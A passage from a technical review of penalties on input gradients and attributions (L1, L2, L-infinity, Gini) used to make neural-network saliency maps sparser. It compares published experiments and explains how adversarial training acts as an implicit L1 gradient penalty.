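$$\mathrm{loss}(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_x\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x)\Big)\Big\|_1,$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The quantity in round brackets is lowest when all classes are equally likely, so it measures how certain the network is. Penalizing its gradient worked better in their trials than penalizing the gradients of probabilities or log-odds.

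To measure sparsity, they counted the inputs whose gradient was at least a tenth of the largest one for the same example. Like the Gini index, this count doesn't depend on the map's scale, so a lower count means the pattern has changed. In the table, performance is accuracy for the two image datasets and AUC for the others. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

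| Dataset | Inputs | Count without penalty | Count with L1 penalty | Performance without | Performance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 49 | 8 | 2 | 0.943 | 0.994 |
| Income from census data | 89 | 35 | 9 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Deaths from sepsis | 47 | 35 | 20 | 0.708 | 0.827 |
| Newsgroup posts | 5,000 | 4,167 | 35 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 408 | 166 | 99.3% | 99.1% |
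| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 1,472 | 1,432 | 80.9% | 79.3% |

In the synthetic data, each label was known to depend on the product of two inputs, and the pair differed between regions of the data. The penalized network had an average count of two.

The sepsis model predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using their demographic details and four-hour summaries of their readings. Its explanations were locally sparse, meaning that each patient's prediction depended on fairly few measurements, which could differ between patients. The learned effect of a laboratory value could also change smoothly as the value moved outside its normal range.

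Only part of the improvement on sepsis comes from penalizing gradients. Without a penalty, the network overfitted so badly that logistic regression beat it, with an AUC of 0.809. An L1 penalty on the network's weights raised its AUC to 0.816 and lowered the count of inputs from 35 to 27. The gradient penalty raised the AUC to 0.827 and lowered the count to 20.

Too much sparsity can hurt performance. In the newsgroup task, the network had to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It did much worse when its explanations depended on only 35 words on average, probably because the evidence was spread over many words.

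### L1 against L2 on photographs

None of these experiments included an L2 gradient penalty, so they can't show that L1 makes gradients sparser than L2. Ross compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using the VGG-16 network. The gradients looked different from those of an ordinary network, but L1 training didn't make them significantly sparser than L2 training did. The thesis gives no sparsity measurements for this comparison. Ross suggested that sparsity in the input pixels might be neither fully achievable nor desirable for complex image classification.

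The L1 penalty did make the networks more resistant to attacks that can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. Such an attack can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the loss's input gradient, so reducing that norm improves resistance even if the gradient is no sparser.

Kiritoshi, Tanno and Izumitani (2019) were more optimistic about L1 in *L1-Norm Gradient Penalty for Noise Reduction of Attribution Maps*, which also used CIFAR-10. They found that the maps were very noisy for networks with batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network by their spread over a batch of images. They added an L1 gradient penalty to the loss to get sparse, interpretable maps.

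Batch normalization doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The original VGG-16 didn't have it, so if Ross trained the network in that form, there may have been less noise for L1 to remove. But the CIFAR-10 network in *The Neural LASSO* used batch normalization after every layer except the pooling layers, and its count fell by only 40 out of 3,072. If L1 makes maps sparser mainly by removing noise from batch normalization, the effect should have been larger there.

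Penalty strength may also explain the difference. Ross and colleagues set the weight by comparing the classification loss with the gradient penalty at the start of training. They used the same 1:10 ratio for both datasets, but the count fell by 59% on MNIST and by only 3% on CIFAR-10. A stronger penalty might have lowered the CIFAR-10 count further, but accuracy had already dropped by 1.6 percentage points.

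In the VGG-16 comparison, Ross scaled the L1 weight by a factor of 100 so that the two penalties would be similar in size. A fixed factor can't keep them similar throughout training, because halving all the gradients halves the L1 norm but cuts the squared L2 norm to a quarter. Comparing networks trained with the L1 and L2 penalties at equal accuracy would be a fairer test.

The measure of sparsity matters too. If the noise in a map falls from half of the largest score to a fifth of it, the map will look much cleaner, but the number of scores above a tenth of the largest won't change. Ross and colleagues described their penalized CIFAR-10 gradients as smaller, sparser and much easier to relate to the images, even though this count had barely changed. L1 maps can also be cleaner than those of an unpenalized network without being sparser than L2 maps. So the two findings on CIFAR-10 don't necessarily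 contradict each other.

The two-pixel example suggests why L1 and L2 might give similar results on photographs. Both penalties remove the large opposing weights (3, −2). After that, the total weight is almost fixed, so L1 penalises (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) about equally and can leave the weight spread over a patch of similar pixels, as L2 does. L1 has more distinct features to select from in a patient's record, where a blood test and an age can't replace each other so easily.

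Images of handwritten digits also have black borders that rarely change from one image to the next. A network can lose its gradients there and stay almost as accurate, which may account for some of the drop in the MNIST count. An L2 penalty might have produced some of the same drop.

### Shrinking every gradient

A penalty on a norm rewards small gradients as well as sparse ones. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, writes the penalized gradient as a product of two factors. When $z$ contains the class scores, $p$ the probabilities computed from them and $y$ a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the product for cross-entropy is

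$$\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss} = \Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}(p - y).$$

The matrix contains the gradients of all the class scores, and $p - y$ is the error in the prediction. Training can reduce the product by making the scores less sensitive to the pixels or by making the error smaller, and neither requires a sparser map.

Suppose a two-class model outputs one score, positive for one class and negative for the other. Two images of the positive class each have a score gradient of (4, 2, 1, 0.5). The model correctly scores one image at 2 and mistakenly scores the other at −2. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the model's scores by a constant.

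| Scores multiplied by | L1 norm of score gradient | L1 norm of loss gradient, correct prediction | L1 norm of loss gradient, mistake | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.01 | 2.74 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.89 | 6.61 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.27 | 14.73 | 0.383 |

The L2 norms follow the same pattern as the L1 norms. The loss gradient for the mistake shrinks whenever the scores shrink. The gradient for the correct prediction can also shrink when the scores grow, because the model becomes more confident and the error gets smaller.

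Ross and Doshi-Velez observed something similar in networks trained by distillation, which divided the class scores by 50 during training but not in the finished networks. The loss gradients vanished on most images but exploded on the others, so their average was still the highest among the methods compared. A penalty averaged over all the images therefore favours smaller scores over larger ones as long as the network makes some mistakes.

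The penalty in *The Neural LASSO* pushes more consistently towards smaller scores. It replaces $p - y$ with $p - 1/K$, which is zero when every class is equally likely. In the two-class model, multiplying the scores by a constant below 1 shrinks both factors for every image.

*L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) penalizes the gradient of each output instead of the gradient of the loss. This removes the error from the penalty, but if the outputs are class scores, scaling them down still lowers the penalty.

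Batch normalization makes shrinking harder but doesn't prevent it. Halving the weights just before a normalization step also halves the spread of the values, and dividing by that spread restores their original size. Training can still shrink the final class scores through batch normalization's learned scale factors, or through a last layer that has no normalization after it.

Several findings fit this explanation. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, stronger penalties generally gave smaller gradients, and the networks gave higher probabilities to the classes they didn't predict. When the penalty was too strong, accuracy was the same on normal and attacked images, as it would be for a network that largely ignored its input. Ross and colleagues also found that their L1 penalty made networks less certain. On CIFAR-10 it shrank the gradients but barely changed the number of inputs that mattered.

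Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) separate the size of the gradients from their pattern more directly in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered within an L2 limit. This training acts roughly like a penalty on the L2 norm of the gradients. As they raised the limit, the L1 norm of the gradients changed, but Hoyer sparsity fell only slightly, and not significantly.

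Shrinking can't be the whole explanation, however, because rescaling a map doesn't make it smoother. The L2 penalty must also have changed the pattern of the gradients. In *The Neural LASSO*, the count, which isn't affected by scale, fell sharply on five of the six datasets. Ross and colleagues describe the result on the synthetic data as both shrinkage and selection. Lunk and colleagues also found that Hoyer sparsity rose when they used adversarial training that limited the largest change to any pixel instead of the L2 norm of the change. This form of training acts as an indirect L1 penalty. So an L1-type penalty can make gradients sparser on CIFAR-10, and shrinking isn't an inevitable result of training on photographs.

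A penalty can also target only the inputs that a network shouldn't use. Ross did this with masks that marked irrelevant inputs, and ordinary double backpropagation is close to the special case in which the mask covers everything. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to concepts inside a network. They penalize the squared attribution of an unwanted concept, such as the background in photographs of birds. Training can then reduce the network's reliance on that concept without shrinking its response to everything else. But somebody has to identify the unwanted concept first, and the penalty doesn't encourage the remaining attributions to be sparse.

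## Penalties on attributions that add up to the output

Attribution methods with the sum property produce scores that add up to the difference between a model's output for an input and its output for a baseline. If that total is fixed and no score is negative, an L1 penalty is the same for a focused map as for a uniform one. L1 penalties on such attributions have still changed what networks learn, because training can shrink the total and remove scores that cancel out. Rewarding a high Gini index encourages sparsity more directly. In an experiment on predicting patients' survival, it produced sparser and more accurate networks than L1 or L2 penalties did.

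### Expected gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients have the sum property. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Each small step from the baseline to the input changes the output a little, and the gradient divides that change among the features. Adding up the changes over all the steps gives the difference $f(x) - f(x')$.

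An ordinary gradient can miss the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of $x = 0$. The integrated gradient is 1, because the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2.

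The result depends on the baseline. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so with a black baseline no black pixel can ever matter. That is a problem for a handwritten 4, which might look like a 9 if the gap at the top were filled in. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors*, therefore introduced expected gradients, which average over baselines from the training data $D$ and over random points along the path:

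$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

These scores add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output for the training data.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the method starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in output that follows. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For example, a model's output might be 0 with neither of two pixels switched, 0.2 with only the first, 0 with only the second, and 1 with both. The first pixel's credit is 0.2 if it is switched first and 1 if it is switched second, so its Shapley value is 0.6. The second pixel's credit is 0 if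 it is switched first and 0.8 if it is switched second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The credits add up to 1 in either order, and so do the Shapley values. An exact calculation generally needs the output for every subset of features, which is impossible for a 784-pixel image of a digit.

### What is left for L1 to act on

If the positive scores in a map add up to $P$ and the negative ones to $-N$, the total is $T = P - N$ and the L1 norm is

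$$P + N = |T| + 2\min(P, N).$$

The L1 norm depends on the size of the total and on how much the scores cancel out, but not on the number of pixels. The maps (3, −2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) all add up to 1, but their L1 norms are 5, 1 and 1. An L1 penalty discourages the first map but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

The attributions for a trained model have a fixed total, but during training the network can reduce that total by moving its outputs closer to the baseline output. Halving all the class scores keeps the predicted class the same but makes the network less certain. With ten classes, a score of 4 for one class and 0 for the others gives that class a probability of 0.86, while a score of 2 gives it 0.45. This lower certainty raises the classification loss when the prediction is correct, so the penalty's weight determines how far the scores shrink.

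A network with several classes can also lower the penalty without changing any probability, because probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. With ten classes, a pixel that adds 0.5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds 5 to the L1 norm if the penalty covers the attributions for every class. Removing these contributions makes the maps emptier. The penalty also strongly favors positive evidence for one class over negative evidence against the rest. Raising the right class's score by 4 adds at least 4 to the norm, while getting the same probabilities by lowering each of the other nine scores by 4 adds at least 36.

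Among maps with the same positive total, an L-infinity penalty favours the uniform one. The largest score in a four-pixel map with a total of 1 can't be lower than 0.25, and only the uniform map reaches that value.

### Networks that compute their own Shapley values

Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, built networks that produce attributions as part of every prediction. The networks consist of small modules, each with only a few inputs, usually two to four. For a module that computes $f$ from two inputs with baseline values $r_1$ and $r_2$, the attribution of the first input is

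$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1, x_2) - f(r_1, x_2) + f(x_1, r_2) - f(r_1, r_2)\big].$$

This takes four evaluations of $f$, and the same four are enough for the second input. Each layer adds up the attributions from many modules and passes them to the next layer. After the last layer, every pixel has one attribution for each class, and the score of a class is the sum of its attributions.

With a single layer, the attributions are exact Shapley values. With several layers they are approximations, but they keep the sum property, and a pixel at its baseline value still gets an attribution of zero. On two small tabular datasets, Yeast and Breast Cancer, the attributions had average errors of 0.050 and 0.017, respectively. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that also works for ordinary networks, had errors of 0.307 and 0.120 on the same models.

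A penalty on these attributions doesn't need double backpropagation, because they are already values inside the network. But the architecture takes roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 82.06% accuracy, slightly above a comparable convolutional network (79.96%) but far below the best result of the time (99.70%).

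### L1 and L-infinity on handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues trained versions of the network on MNIST with an L1 penalty, an L-infinity penalty or no penalty on the final attributions, and another with an L1 penalty on the attributions of every layer. They chose L1 to get sparse explanations, and L-infinity for settings such as security, where a model shouldn't depend too much on any one sensor because an attacker might tamper with it.

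As intended, L1 limited the contributing pixels to a few distinctive parts of each digit, while L-infinity spread the weight over much more of the image. L1 also removed nearly all the negative contributions, which fits the calculation for ten classes. Both penalties made the scores smaller. Wang and colleagues expected this and argued that it shouldn't affect accuracy, because the network's final step normalizes the scores across classes. The predicted class does stay the same if all the scores shrink by the same factor, but the probabilities change.

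They judged the maps by eye. The 99.50% accuracy they report for MNIST is for an unpenalized network trained for ten epochs, while the networks in this comparison were trained for five. When they removed pixels in order of score, most of the L1 network's importance was in the first 100 or so. The L-infinity network degraded less when they removed its top 50.

L1 also reduced computation. Once a pixel's attribution is zero in one layer, it stays zero in all later layers, so the network can skip modules whose inputs are all zero. The L1 networks, especially the one with the penalty on every layer, kept their accuracy best as Wang and colleagues set more of the small attributions to zero.

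They took more precise measurements on the tabular datasets, averaging over 50 networks for each penalty. In the table, variation is the standard deviation of the absolute attributions divided by their mean. Sparsity is presumably the share of attributions at or near zero.

| Dataset | Penalty | Variation | Sparsity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast, 8 inputs | None | 1.05 | 0.003 | 58.7% |
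| Yeast, 8 inputs | L1 | 1.23 | 0.004 | 59.2% |
| Yeast, 8 inputs | L-infinity | 0.77 | 0.003 | 59.2% |
| Breast Cancer, 30 inputs | None | 2.04 | 0.209 | 96.0% |
| Breast Cancer, 30 inputs | L1 | undefined | 0.841 | 96.0% |
| Breast Cancer, 30 inputs | L-infinity | 1.28 | 0.429 | 95.7% |

Variation doesn't depend on scale, so on Yeast the L1 penalty must have changed the pattern of the attributions as well as their size. The change was modest, and hardly any attributions reached zero. On Breast Cancer, L1 made the attributions far sparser without any loss of accuracy. The formula gives the undefined value seen there when every attribution for an example is zero.

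The L-infinity result on Breast Cancer is odd because sparsity doubled while the scores became more even. One explanation is that the scores shrank and more of them fell below a fixed threshold. This could also explain part of the L1 network's rise from 0.209 to 0.841.

### A reward for a high Gini index

Erion and colleagues avoided the problem of scale by training with the Gini index, which rescaling doesn't change. They first average the absolute attribution of each feature over all $n$ examples:

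$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}|\phi_i^\ell|.$$

They then add a penalty to the loss that falls as the Gini index $G$ of these averages rises. With $p$ features, it is

$$\Omega = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j|}{p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\bar\phi_i} = -2G(\bar\phi).$$

The paper's printed formula has $n$ instead of $p$ in the denominator, which only changes the effective weight. For the averages (4, 2, 1, 0.5), the absolute differences over all ordered pairs add up to 23, and the denominator is 4 × 7.5 = 30. That gives a penalty of −0.767 and a Gini index of 0.383, the same index as in the earlier calculation.

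The reward selects features for the model as a whole and doesn't focus each map separately. The next table compares three models on four examples, with positive scores that always add up to 1.

| What the model uses | Gini index of each map | Average absolute scores | Gini index of the averages | Average L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same single feature every time | 0.75 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
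| A different single feature each time | 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| All four features equally every time | 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The model that uses a different feature for each input has perfectly focused maps, but it gets no more reward than the model that always uses every feature. The Gini reward therefore discourages the local sparsity that *The Neural LASSO* aimed for. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* instead computes the Gini index separately for each input's attributions, which would give 0.75 to both models that use one feature per input.

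A feature with an average of exactly zero has a score of zero in every map, so making the whole model sparse can also make individual maps sparser. But examples with large scores dominate the averages. If one map is (100, 0, 0, 0) and another is (1, 1, 1, 1), the averages have a Gini index of 0.72 even though the second map is uniform.

Whether sparsity of the whole model is useful depends on the data. If a model needs only the same few laboratory tests for every patient, doctors may be able to order fewer tests. In photographs, an object can appear anywhere, so rewarding a model for relying on the same few pixel positions would make little sense. Erion and colleagues used the Gini reward only for patient data, and for images they penalized the total variation of each map.

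### Predicting survival from 100 patients

The experiment used a US health survey of 13,000 people. A network used 35 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, to predict whether each person would be alive ten years later. Coding each category as a separate input turned the variables into 118 features. Erion and colleagues trained on only 100 people, tuned the penalty weight on another 100 and tested on everyone else. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples.

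Every network had the same three hidden layers. For most penalties, Erion and colleagues tried 121 weights between $10^{-7}$ and $10^5$ and kept the one with the best AUC on the validation set. They measured sparsity by the Gini index of the averaged expected gradients.

The Gini reward on expected gradients gave a higher AUC and greater sparsity than every alternative except a mixture of the Gini reward and L1. The table gives its advantage as a T statistic, the average difference over the 200 repetitions divided by its standard error.

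| Alternative | Advantage of the Gini reward in AUC (T) | Advantage in sparsity (T) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| L2 on all weights | 13.1 | 31.0 |
| L1 on first-layer weights | 5.2 | 25.7 |
| L2 on first-layer weights | 9.1 | 35.5 |
| L1 on gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| Gini reward on gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| L2 on expected gradients | 16.6 | 35.4 |
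| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |

With 200 repetitions, even a small average advantage can produce a large T statistic. A value of 4.3 corresponds to an average difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, an L1 penalty on all the weights would have given a better AUC in more than a third of the samples. The repetitions also drew on the same 13,000 people and shared most of their test data, so the results may be less certain for other populations.

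The sparsity comparison favours the Gini reward because it measures the same quantity that the reward increases, a bias the AUC comparison doesn't have. With 118 features and 100 people, a network can easily find patterns that exist only by chance, so relying on fewer features probably reduces overfitting. The experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would hold with thousands of training examples.

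An L1 penalty on gradients did poorly on both measures. Erion and colleagues adapted it from *The Neural LASSO* to encourage sparsity of the whole model, averaging the absolute gradients over all patients before taking the L1 norm. This gives the same number as averaging the patients' individual L1 norms, because the L1 norm is a sum of absolute values. An L1 penalty therefore can't favour sparsity of the whole model over sparsity of each map. Penalizing gradients had worked better than penalizing weights on the sepsis data in *The Neural LASSO*, but here penalizing weights worked better.

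### What ignoring scale adds

The fairest comparison between L1 and the Gini reward applies both to expected gradients, so that only the penalty differs. When a patient's scores all have the same sign, their L1 norm equals the distance between the network's output for that patient and its average output. A stronger L1 penalty then makes the predictions more alike without favouring fewer features. Halving every score halves that distance but leaves the Gini index unchanged, so the network can increase the Gini reward only by changing the relative sizes of the scores.

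In the 2021 journal version of the study, Erion, Janizek and Sturmfels argue that an L1 penalty isn't necessarily the best way to get a sparse model, whatever kind of attribution it acts on. They compare a model that puts a weight of $w$ on one feature with a model that puts $w/(2p)$ on each of $p$ features. The L1 norms are $w$ and $w/2$, so the penalty is lower for the model that uses every feature. But that model's weights also add up to half as much, and the two norms would be equal if the totals were. The example shows that an L1 penalty can be lower for scores on a smaller scale even when they are more spread out.

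The same problem arises with other penalties. For images, Erion and colleagues divided each attribution map by its standard deviation before computing the total variation, because otherwise the network could have made the penalty arbitrarily small by scaling down the attributions.

They also tried an equal mixture of the Gini reward and an L1 penalty, to keep the attributions small in absolute terms. It made no significant difference to AUC (p = 0.77) or sparsity (p = 0.62). In theory the mixture could help, because the Gini reward does little to prevent large scores from cancelling each other out. With 118 features, a model that uses only two, with average absolute scores of 100 and 99, has a Gini index of 0.98, compared with 0.99 for a model that uses a single feature. If the two large scores usually have opposite signs, an L1 penalty would strongly discourage the two-feature model. Such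 cancelling was evidently not a serious problem in this experiment.

The attribution method mattered too. A Gini reward on ordinary gradients improved sparsity, but its AUC was no better than that of an L1 penalty on the weights. A feature can have a small gradient and still affect the output strongly, as in the function that goes flat after $x = 1$. A network might therefore concentrate its gradients on a few features while still using many others.

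### How exact the attributions need to be

Expected gradients satisfy the sum property only on average. For the same function, with $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0, a single random point on the path gives a score of 2 or 0 with equal probability, while the correct value is 1. Erion and colleagues found that one random sample per training example was enough for their image models, and explained that the errors average out over thousands of batches. In the survival experiment, they used all 100 training patients as baselines.

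Hesse and colleagues repeated that experiment with the same Gini reward and found that one sample was not enough. The AUC rose as they added samples and matched that of their own method at about 32. One likely reason is that training lasted only 100 steps, which left little time for errors to average out. Another is that the reward uses absolute values, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. For example, an estimate that is 1 half the time and −1 the other half averages 0, but its absolute value averages 1.

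Their method gets exact scores from a single gradient by removing the constant bias terms from every layer. In many common networks, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ then multiplies the output by $\alpha$ as well. Differentiating $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = f(x).$$

Multiplying each input by its gradient therefore gives scores that add up exactly to the output, and they equal the integrated gradients for a baseline of zero.

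Removing the biases hardly changed the AUC in the survival experiment. On ImageNet, it lowered a ResNet-50's top-five accuracy from 92.56% to 91.12%, but a training step was about 130 times faster than with 32 samples of expected gradients. With more than 32 samples, expected gradients did slightly better than the bias-free method in the survival experiment. Hesse and colleagues attribute this to the missing biases and the fixed baseline of zero. In that dataset, zero is the average value of each feature, so an exactly average reading gets a score of zero even if it is a good sign for the patient.

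## Adversarial training as a hidden L1 penalty

Adversarial training uses inputs altered, within a set limit, to raise the loss as much as possible. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, this approximates an L1 penalty on the input gradient. Networks trained this way have more concentrated saliency maps than ordinary networks, even on colour photographs, where explicit L1 gradient penalties had mixed results. However, the networks can lose a lot of accuracy, and by one measure their maps become less stable.

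### From perturbations to norms

The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathrm{loss}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i).$$

The limit on the perturbation $\delta$ means that no pixel can change by more than the budget $\varepsilon$. For a small perturbation, the loss is nearly linear:

$$\mathrm{loss}(x+\delta) \approx \mathrm{loss}(x) + \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j, \qquad g = \nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(x).$$

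Since every pixel has its own limit, each term of the sum can be made as large as possible without affecting the others. The best choice for $\delta_j$ is $\varepsilon$ where the gradient is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative. Each term then equals $\varepsilon|g_j|$, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta) \approx \mathrm{loss}(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(x)\|_1.$$

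For the gradient (4, −2, 1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.01, the worst perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and it raises the loss by 0.075.

Other limits lead to other penalties. If the L2 norm of the perturbation can't exceed 0.01, the worst perturbation points in the direction of the gradient and raises the loss by 0.01 times the gradient's L2 norm, or 0.046. If the limit applies to the L1 norm, the whole change goes to the pixel with the steepest gradient and raises the loss by 0.04, so the penalty is the L-infinity norm. In general, the penalty is the dual norm of the one that limits the perturbation:

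$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\; \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j.$$

The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. An L∞ bound on the perturbation allows every pixel to change, and its dual is an L1 penalty, which favours sparse gradients. If an L1 bound limits the total change across pixels instead, the penalty is L∞, which favours gradients spread evenly over the pixels. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) uses the same kind of duality to obtain group and elastic net penalties.

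*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) tested this approximation on CIFAR-10 by training convolutional networks either with an L1 or L2 penalty on the loss gradient or with the corresponding kind of adversarial training. At equal strength, the two approaches gave nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability to attack.

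In their experiments, penalizing the L1 norm also lowered the L2 norm, penalizing the L2 norm also lowered the L1 norm, and the two averages stayed almost proportional. If both norms fall in exact proportion, Hoyer sparsity stays the same and the map gets fainter without getting sparser.

### Where the approximation holds

In linear regression, the dual-norm formula is exact. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write the adversarial loss for coefficients $\beta$ as

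$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i - x_i^\top\beta| + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

With a separate limit on each input, $\|\beta\|_*$ is the L1 norm of the coefficients. This norm is inside the square, so it matters more for data points with large errors than for those the model fits well.

On records of 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables each, this training gave sparse coefficients that were often almost identical to the LASSO's. Training with an L2 limit resembled ridge regression, which penalizes the squared L2 norm, except that a large enough budget set every coefficient to zero at once, as an unsquared L2 penalty does. Ribeiro and colleagues also proved that when there are more coefficients than data points, training with a small enough budget leads to the solution with the smallest dual norm among those that fit all the data exactly. For L-infinity perturbations, the dual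 norm is the L1 norm.

Neural networks are only approximately linear, and an attack usually takes several gradient steps, recomputing the gradient each time. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) analyses such attacks when they stay in a region where the network is exactly linear. If the loss measures how far the outputs move, then in the limit of very large steps, adversarial training penalizes the largest combined change in the outputs that a perturbation of a given size can cause. This penalty depends on the gradients of all the class scores, and a penalty on the loss gradient alone protects less well against repeated steps.

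Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found no such weakness. In their experiments, gradient penalties gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training on seven-step attacks. But the perturbations were only 0.5% of the pixel range, small enough that a linear approximation should work well.

### Why weak features lose their weight

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues studied models with a single layer, such as logistic regression. Let $y$ be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The adversarial loss is then exactly

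$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w^\top x\big),$$

where $w$ contains the weights and $g$ is an increasing convex function, such as the logistic loss. The L1 norm enters through $g$, so an example that the model classifies correctly and with confidence adds very little pressure to shrink the weights.

Their theorem describes the average effect of one training step. A feature's strength is half the difference between its averages in the two classes, and the theorem assumes that the feature is independent of the others within each class. If the feature's weight is zero, the average step moves it in the direction that helps classification. If the weight already has the right sign, the average step increases its size by at most a positive factor times (strength − $\varepsilon$). With a budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, a feature of strength 0.05 loses weight on average, while a feature of strength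 0.3 can gain it.

The budget thus acts much like the threshold in soft thresholding, but the theorem doesn't determine the final weights. The positive factor is largest when the model makes large errors, so most of the pruning should happen early in training. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and for a group of dependent features the theorem bounds only a weighted average of the changes.

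Sparse weights lead directly to sparse integrated gradients in these models. For a model $F(x) = A(w^\top x)$ with baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \big(F(x)-F(x')\big)\,\frac{w_i(x_i-x'_i)}{\sum_j w_j(x_j-x'_j)},$$

which is zero whenever the weight is zero.

Chalasani and colleagues also proved a link between adversarial training and stability. For the same models, the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus the largest L1 norm of the loss's integrated gradients between the input and any permitted perturbation of it. This follows from the sum property, because at the worst perturbation every pixel's change raises the loss, so no scores cancel. Adversarial training of a single-layer model therefore penalizes attributions as well as gradients.

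### Gini gains on five datasets

They then trained convolutional networks on three image datasets and logistic regression models on two tabular ones, Mushroom (edible or not) and Spambase (spam or not). They compared the effects of adversarial training and of an L1 penalty on the weights. The table gives the average rise in the Gini index of integrated gradients, relative to a model with neither, and the accuracy lost.

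| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy lost, adversarial | Accuracy lost, L1 on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Results were similar for Deep SHAP attributions on the first two datasets, with gains of 0.06 and 0.08 from adversarial training and less than 0.01 from the weight penalty. When Chalasani and colleagues varied the strength of both methods on four of the datasets, adversarial training still gave sparser maps at the same accuracy, especially on images.

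The CIFAR-10 result is the most impressive because the gain in sparsity was larger than on MNIST and the accuracy loss smaller, despite a much smaller perturbation budget. The budget was 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.4% of the range, compared with 30% for MNIST. MNIST had less room for improvement because most of each image is black and the maps were already fairly sparse.

The comparison is less informative about L1 because the penalty acted on the weights, not the gradients. This hardly matters in logistic regression, because the input gradient is the weight vector times a single number, and the two methods tied on the Mushroom data and came close on Spambase. In a deep network, a pixel can affect the output along thousands of paths, so setting many weights to zero may still leave every pixel with a path to the output. The image results show that making weights sparse is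 a poor way to get sparse maps in deep networks, but the experiments didn't test whether adversarial training beats a direct L1 penalty on the gradient.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

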